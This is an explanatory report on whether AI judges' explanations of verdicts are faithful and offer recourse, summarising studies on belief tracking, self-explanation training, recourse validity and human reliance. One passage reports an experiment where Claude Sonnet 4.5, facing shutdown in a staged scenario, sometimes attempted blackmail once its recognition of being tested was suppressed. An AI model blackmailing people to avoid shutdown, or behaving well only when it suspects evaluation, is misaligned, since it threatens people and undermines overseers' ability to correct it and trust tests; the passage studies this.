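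Judge A's verdict formed while it was writing, and most of the change came from the sentence about the method. Judge B was almost certain to answer "Needs work" before it wrote anything, so its written reasons can have had little effect on the verdict. We would expect this pattern from a judge that fails reports for being short and produces a reason afterwards.

We would also expect this result from a judge that detected the missing method while processing the report. To tell these cases apart, the tester can edit the report and measure the starting probability again. Suppose it falls from 95% to 30% when she adds two pages on the method, but stays at 95% when she adds two pages of history. Then the missing method had already influenced the verdict before Judge B wrote its explanation, so the explanation is faithful even though writing it didn't change the verdict.

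Judge A's explanation may be unfaithful despite the jump, because the report's length may have made the sentence about the method more likely. The early readings can also mislead, since the tester forces an answer before the model would have given one. An early probability of 95% may be a first guess that a contrary reason would easily change.

### Finding and repairing the faulty step

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EDIT*, used belief tracking to train a model to mark short exam answers. After each step *k* of the model's reasoning, they read the probability *p*ₖ(*m*) of every possible mark *m* and computed the expected mark, Σ *m* *p*ₖ(*m*). They knew the correct marks, so they could tell whether each step had moved the expected mark towards or away from the correct one. In their opening example, the model correctly credits two points on a four-mark question, then rejects two correct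 phrases because their wording differs from the mark scheme, and gives 2 out of 4.

They also measured how much each step depended on the student's answer. They replaced the answer with a placeholder and calculated how much less likely the same step became:

*G* = log P(step | full input) − log P(step | input without the answer)

They did the same for the mark scheme and the earlier reasoning. A stronger model had labelled some steps as judgements about the answer and others as combinations of earlier conclusions. The median *G* for the answer was 0.72 in the judgements and 0.08 in the combinations, so the measure separates them well. Blanking out the mark scheme affected both kinds of step about equally.

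This measure could also help check a review tool's explanations. If the judge is almost as likely to write "the method is not described" when the consultant's report is blanked out, it might have written that sentence about any report. A high *G* would show that the sentence depends on the report, but the judge might still have reached its verdict for other reasons.

To repair the reasoning behind a wrong mark, Wu and colleagues select the steps that moved the expected mark furthest from the correct one, giving priority to any that depend only weakly on the answer, the mark scheme and the earlier reasoning. The model rewrites a selected step with the correct mark and a checklist of marking points in its prompt, and continues from there four times. If any continuation reaches the correct mark, the repaired reasoning goes into the training set, along with reasoning that was right from the start.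 A second stage of training rewards marks close to the correct one and penalises reasoning if the expected mark strays too far from the correct mark along the way.

The method finds faulty steps only a little better than chance. On history questions, rewriting the chosen step led to the correct mark in 22.0% of attempts, compared with 16.6% for a random step from a similar position. On biology questions, the figures were 33.5% and 30.0%. Many errors probably aren't confined to a single step, and a model that has the correct mark in its prompt may be able to reach it from almost any step.

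Training on the repairs improved the marking. The table covers questions that were not in the training data. The public test covers history, geography and physics. The biology and physics answers come from a private collection of British school exams.

| Test | Before training | After repairs | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test, exactly right | 38.9% | 42.1% | 42.9% |
| Private biology, exactly right | 46.0% | 47.5% | 48.9% |
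| Private physics, exactly right | 42.9% | 45.2% | 44.5% |
| Error in response to edited mark schemes | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

On the public test, agreement with the correct marks, measured by a version of kappa that gives more weight to large errors, rose from 0.727 to 0.794. But the model still gave the wrong mark more than half the time, and the private tests had only two or three unseen questions per subject. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses no internal signals, reached 47.8% on biology.

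Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the internal signals, but in their comparison on history questions, removing the checklist lowered agreement about as much as removing the signals. Agreement fell from 0.863 to 0.817 without the checklist and to 0.820 without the signals.

The last row of the table compares the change in the model's mark with the change in the correct mark after the mark scheme was altered. An error of 0 means that both changed by the same amount. Every version of the model adjusted its marks well when the mark bands moved, but none did when the value of each point changed. Excluding marks of zero, doubling the value of every point raised the untrained model's marks by only 11% of the correct increase, and those of the model trained on repairs by 29%. A model can therefore cite the mark scheme in its reasons and still award marks that don't follow the scheme's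 point values.

The second stage of training could even make belief tracking less informative. It penalises the judge whenever its expected mark is far from the correct one, even at the first step, so it favours reasoning that points to the final mark from the start. A judge trained this way might mark more accurately but look more like Judge B.

### Training a model to report what moved it

If researchers can find out what influenced a verdict, they may be able to train a model to report it. But they can't write the correct explanations in advance, because an explanation that is right for one model may be wrong for another. According to *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), an explanation's faithfulness depends on how the particular model's decisions change under intervention. The paper also finds that models have trouble stating even the factors they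 have correctly identified as influential.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds its training examples from single influential words. If "hate" led a model to classify a message as negative, the example gives "hate" as the explanation. A review tool would need more than one-word explanations, because no single word in the consultant's report corresponds to a missing method.

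Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict the result of an intervention. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", removed the hint, and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They then trained a copy of Qwen to predict these results. On new questions, it got both parts right 83.4% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, scored 58.1%. Qwen without the training scored 8.9%, but this is hard to reconcile with its other scores in the same test, so the comparison with Llama is more informative.

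Li and colleagues take Qwen's lead as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internal workings to explain itself better than another model can. Qwen may instead have been better at the task, but in another of their experiments, a model also explained itself better than other models explained it, and one of those was much larger.

This is encouraging for review tools, though the trained copy answered a narrow question about a hint the researchers had planted. A council could ask a similar copy of its judge, "Would the verdict change if the report described its method?" But the council could not assume the copy would mention unprompted that length had affected the verdict. Training also changed the copy, so it is not quite the model that gave the verdict. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes uses, people must always check such self-reports with more rigorous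 methods.

### What a model can put into words

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for the part of a model's internal activity that the model can put into words. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in that activity that, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce the word now or later. The words whose directions are strongest at a given moment roughly list what the model is ready to talk about. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares the split between activity that can and can't be reported to the way people can describe a plan to go shopping but not how their brains adjust their posture.

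The researchers checked the lens by intervening in the model. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" appeared in the lens before the model answered. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby.

In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal activity. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The information it used to write was therefore at least partly separate from the information it used to answer questions about the text. If a review tool works the same way, its explanation could draw on one internal record of the report while its verdict depends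 on another.

It is unclear whether verdicts bypass the reportable part. When the researchers suppressed the strongest lens directions, the model could still classify a text's sentiment and judge whether a sentence was grammatical, but it did much worse at summaries and multi-step questions. Failing a report for being short might resemble the simple classifications, while weighing its evidence might resemble the multi-step questions. The researchers say they can't predict which tasks need the reportable part.

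One of their tests did compare a stated reason with an internal one. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in 180 runs, and in 71% of them its written reasoning called the situation a test. The researchers then removed the model's internal directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. After that, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test had therefore affected its behaviour, as some of its reasoning implied, but it was not the only influence, because the model still didn't attempt blackmail in most runs.

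A tester could try the same on the consultant's report. If "short" appeared in the lens just before "Needs work", she could remove the corresponding direction and see whether the verdict changed. If "short" did not appear, she could conclude little, because the lens shows only concepts that fit in a single token, and some of its readings make no sense to people. "The method is not described" is about something missing from the report, which may be hard to recognise in a list of words.

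### Is internal evidence the only direct check?

A faithful explanation describes the process that produced the verdict, and that process takes place inside the model. On this view, only internal evidence is direct, and researchers who edit documents and compare verdicts have to infer the process from its results. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that existing tests measure only self-consistency supports this view. Internal methods might also reveal an influence that nobody had thought to test.

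The opposite view is that internal evidence is itself an interpretation, because the numbers inside a model have no labels. Huang and colleagues called one direction "grammar" because of the essays they had used to find it, and they learned what it did by watching the score. Li and colleagues trained Qwen on the results of a behavioural test, in which they removed a hint and asked again. Wu and colleagues needed edited mark schemes to find out whether their internally guided training had made the model follow the rules.

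The second view is more convincing for the council officer's question. She wants to know whether the missing method affected the verdict, and adding the method to the report tests that more directly than any probe. Examining the model's internals is more useful for questions that an edit can't answer, such as whether the verdict was already fixed before the judge wrote its reasons, or whether the same internal process led two reports to fail. It can also help people choose which edits to try.

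The officer will often be unable to look inside the model, because commercial services usually return its text, and sometimes the probabilities of its output tokens, but not its internal activity. A service that returns probabilities and lets her supply part of an answer might allow rough belief tracking, but not if it hides the model's reasoning. She could use all of these methods on an open-weight model running on the council's own computers, but the results would not explain why a different, closed model had failed the consultant's report.

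## Will fixing the named fault change the verdict?

The consultant mostly needs to know what to change, though the officer may never learn what happened inside the model. The council's floor rule requires at least 3 out of 5 on every criterion, so her 2 for method and her 2 for sources are each enough to fail the report. If the tool identifies only the method as a fault and she fixes it, the report will get "Needs work" again because of the sources.

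### Why one true reason may not be enough

Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision. Whether such a change exists depends on all the reasons for the refusal, including those the explanation leaves out.

Call a set of facts *sufficient* if every case that shares those facts ends in refusal, whatever else is true of it. A *reason*, in this strict sense, is a sufficient set with nothing to spare, so that without any one of its facts the rest would no longer guarantee refusal. The consultant's report has two reasons, each consisting of one fact: the low score for method and the low score for sources. An explanation that cites a set of facts *C* is recourse-valid exactly when

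*C* ∩ *R* ≠ ∅ for every reason *R*

Changing the facts cited in an explanation, *C*, can reverse a refusal only if *C* includes at least one fact from every reason for it. Otherwise, at least one reason remains and the refusal stands. If *C* does include a fact from every reason, the facts outside *C* don't contain a complete reason, so they can't guarantee refusal, and some change to the facts in *C* must lead to approval. Arunkumar V takes this result from earlier work in logic and claims no new theory.

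An explanation that cites only one reason always fails when the reasons have no fact in common, but any one complete reason is enough when they all share a fact. Suppose the council fails interview studies that lack consent forms and also interview studies that lack transcripts. Both reasons include the fact that the consultant interviewed people, so "you interviewed people without consent forms" is recourse-valid even if she has no transcripts either. But the change that would work is dropping the interviews, which doesn't help her if the council commissioned an interview study. Arunkumar V therefore treats whatever the person is asking for as fixed. With the interviews fixed, the two reasons no longer share anything she can change, so she needs to hear both.

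Independent reasons also mislead a tester who edits one thing at a time.

| Version of the report | Method | Sources | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | Needs work |
| Method repaired | 4 | 2 | Needs work |
| Sources repaired | 2 | 4 | Needs work |
| Both repaired | 4 | 4 | Pass |

If the tester only fixes each fault separately, the verdict stays the same both times, so neither fault looks necessary to it. She might then dismiss "the method is not described" as a rationalisation, although it was one of the two reasons the report failed.

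She would do better to start from the version with both repairs and put the faults back one at a time. Each fault brings back "Needs work" by itself, so each is enough to fail the report. With ten suspected faults, this takes ten tests, while trying every combination of repairs would take 1,023. Testing one fault at a time would miss faults that fail a report only in combination, and it needs a repaired version that passes.

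### Seven systems with exact rules

Arunkumar V turned seven real sets of rules into programs. Three determine who can get food assistance, public housing or student aid in the United States. The other four control access to computer systems, for example who may edit a shared document. Because the rules are exact, a program can check every combination of facts and list every reason for each refusal.

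In six of the seven systems, when a refusal had two or more reasons, there was a 95 to 100% chance that fixing just one of them, whichever it was, would not reverse the refusal. In the seventh, modelled on GitHub's permissions, the reasons share a fact about the user's role, so fixing one is always enough. Under the benefit rules, 2,204 of the 2,292 combinations of facts that bar a family from public housing do so for at least two reasons. But real applicants are not spread evenly over these combinations, so this is not the share of actual refusals with multiple reasons.

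Arunkumar V drew 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with one reason from each system, 420 in all. Twenty language models explained them, though the larger ones explained only the 210 with several reasons. In the main condition, each model received the facts, the rules and the decision, and wrote two to four sentences for a log. Another model listed the facts each explanation cited, and the program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the refusal. When a person listed the cited facts for a sample of 200 explanations, the result was the same 95% of the time. The study scored 141,750 explanations.

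The study uses a measure called AUROC to test whether knowing that an explanation cites a true reason helps identify the explanations that give recourse. AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5.

When a refusal had one reason, citing the true reason predicted very well whether the explanation offered a way to reverse it, with an AUROC of 0.93 for the small open models. When a refusal had several reasons, the AUROC across all 20 models was 0.49, which is about chance, so confirming that the cited reason was true would not have helped a checker predict whether fixing it would work. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% offered no way to reverse the refusal.

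The number of complete reasons in an explanation was a better guide to whether it offered recourse. Explanations with two or more complete reasons offered recourse 75% of the time, compared with 49% for those with one and 48% for those with none. An explanation can mention a fact from each reason without giving any of them in full.

The strongest models gave recourse much more often than the weak ones. On refusals with several reasons, the five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave it 92 to 99% of the time. The rate was 44 to 97% for open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters and 23 to 70% for those with 8 to 21 billion. The rates fell as the number of reasons rose.

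| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Open models with reasoning on | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The middle column covers four open models that wrote out their reasoning first. Without that reasoning, three of them gave recourse in only 40 to 77% of the refusals with several reasons, and the fourth fell in the same range at a low reasoning setting. More reasoning also helped two of the three frontier models that Arunkumar V retested on the hardest refusals. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76 to 93% and GPT-6 Luna from 76 to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 78%.

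The bottom row matters for documents because they often have many faults, though not every fault is enough for a refusal.

### Asking a judge the right question

Three AI judges, each given the rules and the facts of the case, rated a sample of 2,800 explanations of refusals with several reasons. Asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84 to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely distinguished explanations that gave recourse from those that didn't (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance).

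The judges also rated whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts that the explanation cited. On this question, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97, Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, and Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. Asking the right question therefore helps only if the judge can answer it well, and Arunkumar V could tell the strong judges from the weak one only by comparing their ratings with an exact answer.

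### Getting an explanation that works

Arunkumar V tried asking three small models exactly what the person would need to change, but that prompt made almost no difference. Asking the model to name every rule that caused the refusal worked much better. It raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had started below 90%. The frontier models had little room to improve and gained at most 5 points.

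With this prompt, the small models cited 4.6 facts on average, up from 3.3, and for ten of the eleven models a larger share of those facts had nothing to do with the refusal. An explanation that cites every fact a person could change is always recourse-valid, so a high score means little unless most of the cited facts are relevant.

If the organisation owns the program that makes the decision, it can compute the reasons and put them in the prompt. With every reason supplied, the three small models averaged 95%. This seems the best arrangement where possible, because the language model then only has to put the reasons into readable sentences.

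Recourse validity still overstates how useful the advice is, because it requires only that *some* change to the cited facts would work. An explanation may cite the right facts but suggest the wrong change. To test this, Arunkumar V extracted the changes that the three small models proposed and reran the decision with exactly those changes. The advice worked for 17 to 21% of the explanations, while 25 to 34% were recourse-valid. When 13 models wrote for the applicant with no length limit, the advice worked in 8 to 56% of cases, depending on the model, while recourse validity was 37 to 95%.

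Under the benefit rules, 45 to 86% of the combinations with several reasons for ineligibility include at least one that the applicant can't change, such as citizenship. The helpful answer in these cases is that no change would make the applicant eligible, but the study did not measure whether models give this answer.

### When the judge has no exact rule

All these decisions followed exact rules. The council's pass rule is also exact if ordinary code applies it to the scores. Under the floor rule, the reasons are the criteria that scored below 3, so the code can list them all.

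Under a rule that requires a minimum mean score, a consultant whose total is one point short would pass with one more point on any criterion without full marks. An explanation that names any one of these criteria therefore gives the consultant a way to pass.

In both cases the calculation starts from scores an AI judge has assigned. The consultant can use it to work out that she would pass with a 3 for method and a 3 for sources, but not whether two new pages on method would earn a 3.

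If the judge bases its verdict on an overall impression, it has no list of reasons to complete. Each repair may raise the chance of a pass, but the only way to estimate by how much is to make the repair and run the tool several times. The percentages from the seven rule systems don't apply to such a judge, and another result suggests its explanations could be much worse. Gemma-4-31B, the best open model, gave recourse in 97% of the refusals with several reasons when the prompt included the rules, but in only 58% when it didn't. For public housing, the rate fell from 100% to 15%.

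### Do revised papers score higher?

To test judges that have no exact rules, researchers have revised papers as the reviews asked and then had them reviewed again. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference in which DeepSeek-R1 played all the reviewers. It reviewed 100 real papers submitted to ICLR and 100 that language models had written on the same topics, with predicted results instead of real experiments. Papers that averaged below 6 out of 10 failed, and another DeepSeek model then revised them according to their reviews.

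| Failed papers | Average of all 100 | Before revision | After one revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 by people | 5.94 | 5.66 | 6.02 | 0.36 |
| 22 by AI | 6.21 | 5.79 | 6.09 | 0.30 |

Some of this gain would probably have appeared without any revision. A paper's score depends partly on luck, and papers selected for low scores include more than their share of unlucky ones. Their scores will therefore be higher on average at a second reading, an effect known as regression to the mean.

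Regression to the mean alone should bring a group's average score back no further than the average of all the papers it came from. The revised AI papers stayed below that average, so luck could explain their whole gain, but only if it accounted for about 70% of the typical difference between papers' scores. The revised human papers ended 0.08 points above their average, so something else must have helped them.

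Scores from models that had not selected the papers give a better estimate of the gain from revision. On the AI papers, the first revision gained 0.10 points from GPT-4o, 0.19 from Qwen3 and nothing from Gemini 2.5, or about 0.10 on average. That is a third of the gain from DeepSeek-R1. The rest of DeepSeek-R1's gain may be luck, or it may reflect that the revisions followed its own comments. Measuring the luck directly would require submitting the original papers again.

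The revising model's style may also have contributed. When Li and colleagues had a language model polish 40% of the text in human-written papers without changing the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This gain of 0.25 points from wording alone is about 70% of 0.36.

They also checked by hand whether the revisions had dealt with the reviewers' complaints about the AI papers. They set aside 56 complaints that needed real work, such as new comparisons. Of the remaining 174, which rewriting could have fixed, they counted 81 (47%) as improved. However, their figures for the two groups of complaints add up to 194 after that exclusion, which would make the share 42%.

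By the third round, every AI paper had passed. That is less impressive because each paper had several chances and needed to reach 6 only once. A paper with a 40% chance of passing on each attempt has a 92% chance of passing within five attempts, even if nobody improves it.

### Faults in the work and faults in the idea

An AI system that can run experiments has more ways to answer a reviewer. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave such a system 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected, with their code. Over five rounds, the system edited the code, ran new experiments and updated each paper. The real conference reviews guided the first round. After that, an AI reviewer with no memory of earlier versions reviewed each new version.

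The AI reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53, which is the average of each paper's best score in five revisions. Regression to the mean is less of a concern because human decisions, not this reviewer's scores, determined which papers were in the set. But the best of five varying scores will usually be high even if the papers haven't improved. If the scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five would average 1.16 points above a typical score, which equals the reported gain.

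Vats and colleagues report every score for ten randomly chosen papers. The originals average 5.3, and the average rises to 6.6 if we take each paper's best revision but only to 5.8 if we take the last one.

A comparison condition gives better evidence that the reviews helped. In it, the system got the same general instruction to criticise its own work in every round, and its papers improved less, although they had just as many chances to score well by luck. However, the reviewer that scored both sets had also written the comments that guided one of them. Stanford's review tool, whose comments the system never saw, also scored the guided papers higher after revision (up from 5.50 to 6.15, again using the best revision), but it did not score the comparison papers.

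The system resolved 128 of 150 faults of execution, such as missing comparisons or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 faults of idea, such as a lack of novelty. Vats and colleagues don't explain how they decided that a fault was resolved. They had told the system to keep each paper's central idea and to record a complaint as unresolved if answering it would mean replacing that idea, so the low number of resolved faults of idea is partly a result of the instructions. But most authors who revise a paper are in a similar position, and the complaints about novelty were generally well founded. The researchers checked the 14 surviving objections that cited earlier work and found that all 23 cited papers existed and supported the objections.

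Fixing most or all of a paper's faults of execution may not raise its score. In one of the ten papers, the system fixed seven of the eight faults, and the paper scored 5 both before the first round and after the last. In another, it fixed all nine, and the score started at 7 and then went to 5, 5, 7, 4 and 7. The problems with each paper's idea remained. The reviewer also starts afresh each time, so it can find new faults after the old ones are fixed.

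Vats and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro sort the criticisms of 500 other rejected papers. The model attributed 48% of the rejections to execution, 35% to the idea and 17% to both. If that is roughly right, about half of these authors could have fixed every fault of execution and still faced an objection to the idea that was enough to reject the paper.

### Do models know what would change their own verdicts?

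The consultant could also ask the tool how much she needs to change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can answer that question about their own decisions. Seven models judged simple cases, such as whether a house with a given floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors would cost more than $1.5 million. The researchers collected each model's answer for every combination of these facts, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each decision. They then asked the model to change the facts so that its decision would reverse, and tested the altered case in a fresh session.

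The models nearly always found a change that worked, but it was usually far too big. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time. To get a house above $1.5 million, though, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house allowed, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. A review tool that did the same might suggest that the consultant rewrite everything, which would probably work but would not show her what was wrong.

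When asked for the smallest change, the models usually suggested one too small to alter the decision. In a similar test on people's incomes, the share of suggested changes that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any of the three tasks. Unstable decisions don't explain the failures, because 91% of one Llama model's failed suggestions failed every time across 50 rewordings of the question.

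These models date from 2024 and 2025. Mayne and colleagues found no benefit from reasoning, while Arunkumar V found a large one, probably because the models in that study were given the rules and could work out the answer. An AI judge that decides by overall impression has no such rules, so its claim that "a paragraph on method would be enough" deserves little trust until someone adds the paragraph and runs the tool again.

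### What the law asks of reasons

In some fields, the law requires reasons for a refusal. Under Regulation B, which sets lenders' duties under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must either give specific reasons or tell applicants that they can request them within 60 days (quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*). The lender may not simply cite its internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score (reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*), so "Needs work: below the pass mark" would not meet the standard.

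The reasons must also be the principal ones and must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) explains. This comes close to requiring faithfulness, since a fact about the applicant is not enough if it played no part in the decision. In *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, warned that lenders using AI often can't meet this duty by picking reasons from its sample forms. The CFPB has since archived that guidance, but the regulation is still in force.

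None of these duties requires that acting on the reasons would change the decision. Arunkumar V points out that, according to the CFPB's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. A lender with six independent grounds for refusal could follow this advice, give four true reasons, and refuse the applicant again on the other two after the four are fixed.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions about people that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. Arunkumar V cites Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, who argued in 2017 that under the regulation people may learn how the system works in general but have no right to an explanation of their own case.

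The EU's Court of Justice read the article more generously in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result from the customer's data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company might meet this duty by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result.

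That is closer to recourse than anything in Regulation B. Neither law is likely to cover the consultant, because she is not applying for credit and an officer makes the final decision on her report. But with the kind of explanation the Court suggested, she would have known that describing the method would raise one score but leave the verdict at "Needs work".

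## Who can check an explanation, and how should the check be run?

Unless the council lets the consultant resubmit, she can't learn that the verdict stays at "Needs work" even after she describes her method. She has only the explanation and her own report. She can check whether the stated faults are real, and nobody is better placed to point out that the method is in a diagram on page 3. But she can't see how the tool treats other people's reports, and she would naturally prefer the complaint to be wrong.

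An expert in evaluation can also judge how much a fault matters. It took a particle physicist, for example, to recognize that an AI reviewer's complaint about missing documentation was true but irrelevant in that field. But even an expert can't tell from the report and the explanation what caused the verdict. Finding out requires running the tool on altered reports, which the officer or anyone else able to submit documents can do. They need expertise to write a convincing method section, but not to swap an author label.

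### Giving the job to another AI

A second language model could check explanations far more cheaply than an expert, but a fluent explanation may sway it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) measured this effect on factual questions. Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 500 questions and wrote out its reasoning. Only 23.2% of its answers were right. Ten AI judges then marked each answer right or wrong, once from the answer alone and once with the reasoning attached.

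The paper gives the judges' errors as shares of all answers. The table converts them into shares of the wrong answers and shares of the right answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | With reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
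| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning made the weak judge accept nearly everything. With the reasoning, Claude became much better at catching wrong answers, but it also rejected almost half of the right ones. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 84% because most of the answers were wrong. If half of them had been right, the same error rates would have lowered its accuracy from 81% to 74%. A council whose tool mostly states real faults could therefore get less accurate checks by showing a strong checker the tool's reasoning.

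Strong judges could also be persuaded. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning.

Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, into Qwen's reasoning. When the sentences came at the start, GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of the same answers, down from 48.6% without them. When they came at the end, it accepted 39.2%. So the judges were partly responding to how well the reasoning read.

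The judges had to answer without any reasoning of their own, and they had no document to consult. A checker that must find the relevant passage in the consultant's report has an easier task. Even so, the council should first test the checker on a set of true and false complaints about reports it knows well, and count how many true complaints the checker rejects and how many false ones it accepts.

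### When an expert rejects the reasons

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) compared a model's apparent reasons with a lawyer's view of them. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a small model for legal text, to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used two automatic techniques, MaRC and ISR, to pick out the passages that seemed to have influenced each prediction.

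A legal expert read the passages from ten cases and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that there was one. The passages from ISR met neither test in nine cases, and those from MaRC met neither in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". The passages that another lawyer had chosen from the same cases were fewer, longer and much more informative.

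The researchers also tested faithfulness by removing the passages, or keeping only them, and measuring the model's confidence in its prediction. On scales where higher is better, MaRC scored 0.78 for removal and 0.61 for keeping, ISR scored 0.62 and 0.28, and passages chosen at random scored 0.45 and 0.25. The researchers call the MaRC and ISR scores strong, but ISR's second score is barely better than the random one. ISR did better than MaRC in a third test, in which the researchers retrained the model without the selected words.

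The expert judged whether the passages would justify the outcome to a lawyer. This tests their plausibility, so it doesn't show that they were unfaithful. Suppose LEGAL-BERT had learned that certain dates and place names tend to accompany violations. A faithful explanation would then consist of dates and place names, and any lawyer would reject it. The lawyer would have good reason to distrust the model, but not the explanation. The technique that extracted the passages could also be at fault. Reading the passages can't distinguish these possibilities, but deleting them and running the model again can at least show whether they affected the prediction.

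Likewise, if the council's tool returned "Needs work: the report is short", an evaluation expert would call that a poor reason, but it might accurately describe why the tool reached that verdict.

Namazov and colleagues also had three AI judges assess the same 30 sets of passages, ten from each technique and ten from the other lawyer. Llama 3.1 70B agreed best with the expert on whether the passages were sufficient, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.40, which is usually called fair. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71, so the true agreement could be close to nothing or quite good. Gemma 2 27B scored −0.03 when given no examples. The study used older open models and a single expert, so the result is weak evidence of what a stronger model could do. The researchers limited the manual analysis to ten cases because expert time had already cost them thousands of euros.

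### Do explanations make people accept wrong verdicts?

The officer also checks the tool each time she decides whether to follow it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) studied a similar decision by asking 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not measurably change their accuracy.

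In that experiment, people had a list of facts about the student but could not work out the right answer from it. Explanations can help more when the reader can follow the argument. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used logic questions from the US law school admission test, chosen so that the AI got 40% of them wrong. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also saw an explanation from ChatGPT-5 corrected 47.5% and accepted more of the AI's right answers. Each group had only 20 people, and even the group with explanations missed more than half of the mistakes.

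The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles. In one test, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% at first, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Only the explanation made them more confident.

More accurate models don't necessarily write explanations that are easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on maths and factual questions, using AI raters to judge whether each answer was right. The justifications from the most accurate models tended to be the least helpful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because raters missed more of the wrong ones. In a small test, 19 students judged 83.6% of maths answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. Each figure comes from about 150 judgements, so the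 difference is about four judgements and could easily be chance.

The experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the officer's situation. In it, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research, with two evidence documents one click away. People used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when they had an explanation supporting the verdict and 35.5% of the time without one, a difference that may be due to chance. But 83% of those without an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 57% of those who had one. The officer may likewise read less of the report when the AI gives her a fluent reason.

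Experience with AI may help, but not reliably. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations led people without AI experience to switch to a wrong suggestion in 73.3% of relevant cases, compared with 36.9% for experienced users. Bar charts misled experienced users more often than text did, in 59.0% of cases.

The officer would be wise to look for the method herself, and write down what she finds, before she opens the tool's verdict. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of ways to grade legal exam answers, recommends the same for examiners, because second readers drift towards a grade they have already seen.

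### An audit in eight steps

No single checker can answer every question about the tool, so the council needs to combine the work of several. In the table, an outsider is someone who can submit documents to the tool but has no access to its settings or the council's files.

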